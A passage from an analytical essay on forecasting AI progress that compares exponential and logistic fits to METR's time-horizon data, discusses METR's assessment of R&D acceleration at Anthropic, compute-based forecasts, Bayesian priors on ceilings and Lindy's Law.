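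Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses them to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's real-task horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. The 16-minute estimate includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, so OpenAI's ratio is uncertain, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate a 33-fold gap.

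### Faster progress at Anthropic

A different series gives some evidence on whether growth was slowing in late 2026. Four METR researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

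The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration (1.5 to 2.8) mentioned in the introduction, which METR calculated from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A ratio below 1 would mean slowing, and the whole interval is above 1, so slowing is very unlikely on this index. In its overall judgment, quoted by thezvi, METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This wider range is better to use because the statistical interval doesn't account for uncertainty about what the index measures. The interval may also be too narrow if someone chose October 2025 as the breakpoint after looking at the data.

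The estimate depends on recent models that outsiders cannot use. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, according to Infobae, and adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace otherwise did not change. A jump and a faster slope are hard to tell apart when only a few points follow the break, and they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

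METR says the ratio could also be too high because the index consists of easily verified tasks and because progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with the frontier, which would not speed up the frontier itself. But METR thinks the ratio could be too low as a guide to future progress if automation spreads to more of the research.

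The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in the same essay, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two claims do not directly contradict each other, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of training compute, but they would lead to different expectations about what happens once spending slows. In informal polls, some employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR treated that as very weak evidence.

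Readers also cannot check the reasoning in full, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers. Some of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was missing too much, and notes that critics question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident in the conclusion.

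### Which ceilings remain possible

Later measurements refute the claim that the 50% horizon on METR's tasks was levelling off in 2025 towards a ceiling of about 3.4 hours, and they make a ceiling of five or six hours very hard to defend. They do not refute logistic growth in general. If the true frontier horizon is 16 hours and the ceiling is 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, a logistic curve reaches 16 hours only about 20 days later than its early exponential trend would have. The error in a single METR estimate is many times larger than that delay.

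The product model is even more flexible. If horizons keep rising, its defenders can add a third sigmoid for whatever came after reasoning, and Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough would extend the growth. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how high the existing components can go, no future measurement could contradict the model. The single sigmoid was a cruder account of AI progress, but it gave a date and implied a ceiling, so METR could show it was wrong by measuring only a few more models.

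## Evidence from outside the series: known limits, mechanisms and past forecasts

Facts from outside the series can sometimes show whether METR's measurements follow an exponential or a logistic with a distant ceiling, even though refitting the measurements will not. The most useful fact would be the ceiling's height.

### A ceiling from outside the data

If an analyst already knows the ceiling K, the logistic becomes a straight line:

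ln(y/(K − y)) = k(t − t0).

Only the growth rate k and the inflection date t0 remain to be estimated, so the curve has as few parameters as an exponential. The next table shows how much this helps with the ten invented measurements, whose true ceiling is 800 minutes.

| Ceiling | Inflection, 95% range (years after first point) | Level in year 5, 95% range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 2.9 to never | 290 to 2,700 or more |
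| Fixed at 800 | 3.7 to 4.0 | 620 to 700 |
| Fixed at 400 | 3.0 to 3.3 | 365 to 385 |

The true values are 3.8 years and 670 minutes. Fixing the ceiling at the right value turns a useless forecast into a good one, but fixing it at a wrong value produces an even narrower range that is far from the true values. The quality of the fit hardly shows the error, because the sum of squares with a ceiling of 400 minutes is only 13% above the minimum.

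Reviewers can estimate a benchmark's ceiling by checking a random sample of its answer key. If 20 of 200 sampled items are faulty, the highest attainable score is about 90%, give or take 4 points. The ceiling affects how a series should be read. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a score of 50% is the inflection point. If the ceiling is 57%, as Epoch AI's error rate for part of FrontierMath implies, the inflection point is 28.5%, and a series at 50% is well past it. But this is an instrument ceiling, so it only helps predict when the test will stop measuring improvement.

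The population is an upper bound on how many people an epidemic can infect, but the actual ceiling is lower. Sandberg and colleagues suggest estimating it from R0, the number of people each infected person infects at the start. New infections begin to decline once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has been infected (half if R0 is 2). That formula underestimates the ceiling because infections continue after the peak. In the standard model, about 80% of people eventually catch a disease with an R0 of 2, and 58% if R0 is 1.5. Early estimates of R0 are often uncertain by at least the difference between those two values, so even a well-understood mechanism may leave a wide range of possible ceilings.

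### Compute instead of the calendar

Progress in AI depends on inputs, especially compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use for training and experiments. If a series plotted against dates shows a slowdown, extra compute may be achieving less, or developers may be adding less of it. Plotting capability against compute can separate these two causes.

Fitting scores against compute instead of dates adds information only if compute and time are not closely correlated. At the frontier, compute has grown almost exponentially, so its logarithm has risen nearly linearly with time, and a curve fitted to log compute would look much like one fitted to dates. The extra information has to come from models that used different amounts of compute at about the same time.

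Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of such models, mostly ones that anyone can download. For each of six benchmarks they fitted

score = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz))),

where z is the logarithm of the compute used in a model's initial training, and y₀ + L, the ceiling, cannot exceed 100%. They fitted the curve so that only 2% of models with a given amount of compute would score above it. They then checked it against models from the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%.

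That check is easier to pass than it sounds, because a curve drawn far above every model would have 100% of models below it and miss the target by only 2 percentage points. On a stricter score that also penalises curves for being too high, the sigmoid did about 21% better than a constant that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only within the range of compute used to fit it. Their results are good evidence that the relationship was fairly stable from one period to the next, but weak evidence about where scores would level off with much more compute.

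Mathematics was the main exception. For 13-billion-parameter models, the estimated attainable score on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. A ceiling fitted to the early scores would have reflected the training methods of the time.

#### A forecast built on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast METR's series this way. In their model, the 50% horizon Y depends on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency A:

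Y = F(A·C).

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ.

Here β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ how strongly progress responds to experimental compute. Dividing by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β)·E^λ. That rate is steady only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

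growth rate of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·g,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon.

They tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. A common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. They do not treat the test as decisive, because the line flattened a little at the top and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

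The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This delays the one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and the one at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon has more doublings left when growth slows. For example, if the doubling time of both horizons rises from 7 months to 14 when the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is 8 hours, the 50% horizon is about two doublings short of a working month (167 hours) and reaches it 14 months late. The 80% horizon is more than four doublings short and reaches it 31 months late. Allowing for the flattening in the two model families lengthens the delays further, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

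In the main version of the model, the horizon keeps doubling for as long as compute does, only more slowly, so this slowdown is not saturation. A logistic curve fitted across it would probably still give a finite ceiling, and an analyst without the spending data could not tell that budgets had caused the slowdown.

The forecast already looks too slow. If Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 16 hours in April 2026 and the doubling time stays at METR's latest 3.6 months, the horizon will reach one month around April 2027, two years earlier than forecast even without a slowdown. The most likely weak point is the assumption that compute alone limits research, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable. This assumption rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research themselves, to which METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Their estimate that algorithms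 improve 3.5-fold a year is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Priors on the ceiling

A Bayesian fit can use outside knowledge that is too vague to fix K. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible ceiling by the likelihood of the data:

posterior(K) ∝ likelihood(K) × prior(K).

With a short series, the prior can almost entirely determine the result. The next table shows the results of combining the same profile likelihood for the ten invented measurements with four different priors, each of which could seem neutral.

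| Prior | Median ceiling before the data (minutes) | Median ceiling after the data (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in K, 200 to 10,000 | 5,100 | 4,500 |
| Flat in K, 200 to 100,000 | 50,100 | 48,000 |
| Flat in log K, 200 to 100,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Flat in 1/K, 200 to no ceiling | 400 | 670 |

Raising the upper limit of the flat prior tenfold raises the estimate about tenfold, because the likelihood hardly changes once K is above a few thousand minutes and the posterior there has nearly the same shape as the prior. The last prior comes closest to the true ceiling of 800 minutes, but this is partly luck, since it strongly favours low ceilings and the true one happens to be low.

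Three checks show whether the data or the prior produced an estimate. The simplest is to plot the prior and posterior together, since the data added little if the two look alike. The second is to move or widen the prior, refit, and see whether the estimate changes. The third is to simulate series with different ceilings, say 800 and 8,000 minutes, and fit them with the same prior. If the posteriors are nearly the same, the real series does not contain enough information to distinguish those ceilings either. The second check should be applied to the five-point experiment by Sandberg and colleagues, where a prior from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 2 would have shown how far the data could move the estimate back towards the true ceiling of 1.

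Reporting the likelihood ratio lets readers apply their own priors. In the invented series, the data are about twice as likely with a ceiling of 730 minutes as with no ceiling. A reader who initially thought that having no ceiling was ten times as plausible as having this one should still think it about five times as plausible after seeing the data.

If even the scale of the ceiling is unknown, Sandberg and colleagues suggest a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the ceiling exceeds x is y/x for a current level y. The median ceiling is then twice the current level, which puts the current level halfway up the curve. They point out that this is an odd place to expect to be, because a quantity following an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time.

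### The record in other fields

In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert forecast that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later forecasts of an imminent global peak and found that they had fairly consistently failed, even though oil is finite and the data are plentiful.

Forecasts of COVID-19 failed in similar ways. One study, published in July 2020, forecast a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Reported cases passed that total by the end of July, and by September 2021 they were more than ten times as high. A sigmoid that a data scientist fitted to US cases in April 2020 matched the data very well at first but not later.

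In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten adds the examples of solar power and birth rates. The International Energy Agency projected year after year that solar installations would level off, but world capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 700 in 2020. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off too soon. Alexander puts the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data first on his list.

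Some forecasts of levelling off were right. US oil production peaked in 1970 and stayed below that peak for more than four decades, until shale drilling raised it to new records. Hubbert's forecast took its ceiling from estimates of recoverable oil, not from the production curve. An estimate of 150 billion barrels implied a peak around 1965, and 200 billion implied one around 1970. The broadband forecasts by Christodoulos and colleagues also did well, but they began after the inflection point.

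The famous failed forecasts are not a representative sample, because people remember them for having failed. Sandberg and colleagues also say that they had no comprehensive set of COVID-19 forecasts. Some of the famous failures are not sigmoid fits. The energy agency's projections are scenarios based on policy assumptions, and some peak-oil forecasts used other methods.

Counting failed forecasts is a misleading way to judge skill at predicting when growth will end. If a trend grows for twenty years and then stops, someone who predicts every year that it is about to stop will be wrong nineteen times and right once, while someone who always predicts another year of growth will have the opposite record. Neither has any skill at predicting the end, and the second forecaster's single miss may matter most. A fair test would choose many growing series without looking at how they ended, fit both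 kinds of curve at the same stage of each, and compare the forecasts. The collected failures are consistent with the simulations, in which early sigmoid fits put the ceiling too low, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### "About as long again"

Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, and that the best way to predict when is to understand the process behind it. Without that understanding, Alexander argues, the default should be Lindy's Law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. For example, if a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely, but not if the sign says 100,000 years ago.

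The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule in 1993. For a trend of age a, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

a / (a + s).

Alexander dates AI's current trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median remaining time is seven years. (The essay says "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite.) The 95% range runs from about 66 days to 273 years, so almost no outcome could count against the forecast.

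Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, wants forecasters to state beforehand what would prove them wrong, and complains that METR hasn't done this for its exponential. The complaint is too harsh on METR, because a fixed doubling time implies a value for every new release, and it applies much better to Lindy's Law.

#### The starting date and the clock

The 22% depends on when the trend began. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander's follow-up, lists several landmarks that could serve as the start.

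| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 3% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The last row is at least as defensible as Alexander's choice, because the essay applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index sped up in April 2024.

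How time is measured matters even more. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an estimate cited by Whitfill and colleagues, so the total ever used doubles about every six months. If time is measured by that total instead of by the calendar, "as long again" means about six months.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced the same problem when estimating when AI will match people at virtually any cognitive task. Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which is nearly the same formula. After 64 years without success, it gives a 20% chance of success in the next 16. Davidson rejected the rule because it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. With more plausible starting odds, the central estimate of the chance of success by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year counted as an attempt, 8% if attempts were measured by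 researchers' work, and 15% if they were measured by compute.

#### What the rule leaves out

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows where the rule's apparent power comes from. Gott argued that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a phenomenon's life. That is true of an observer who does not know its age. Once the age is known, the chance of surviving another s years is

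Π(a + s) / Π(a),

where Π(T) is the prior probability that such a phenomenon lasts longer than T. This equals Gott's formula for every a and s only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T. The rule is therefore a particular prior, and it suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

The rule has sometimes succeeded. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, recounts that Gott gave the Berlin Wall a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. But a forecast that uses even a little knowledge of the subject can do better. In 1996, the rule gave the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the championship in 1917, a 10% chance of winning another by 2005. Assuming that every team had an equal chance each year put the probability at 26%, and the White Sox won in 2005. One title is weak evidence that the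 second estimate was better, but that estimate was at least based on a relevant fact.

Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and developers have spending plans, so there is evidence about the time scales of AI progress. The compute-based forecast used such plans to place a slowdown around 2028, which Lindy's Law could not have done. This is consistent with Alexander's essay, which offers the law only to people who treat AI as a black box. The argument works against anyone who concludes that growth will end soon merely because it must end eventually, but it does not make seven years a good estimate for someone who knows about the inputs.

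#### Successive technologies

A long trend may also come from a succession of technologies that each level off. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which propellers, turbojets and ramjets raised in turn. By 1976 the record had been rising for about 70 years, so the rule gave a 3% chance that the rise would end within two years. That year's record of about 3,500 km/h still stands. The trend's age gave no sign that governments and companies would not pay for a faster successor.

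*New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies by applying the rule to the technologies themselves. An advance as large as the transformer, which is nine years old in 2026, would have a 25% chance of arriving within three years, and one as large as deep learning would have a 25% chance within about five. Alexander expects such an advance to take over wherever current methods stall. The 25% figures are no better founded than the original 22%, because the list of landmarks was drawn up in hindsight and the rule still needs a starting date for each. The reply is stronger against people who infer a lasting plateau from the limits of today's models, because they would also have to show that no successor is coming, and a curve fitted to today's models contains no information about that.
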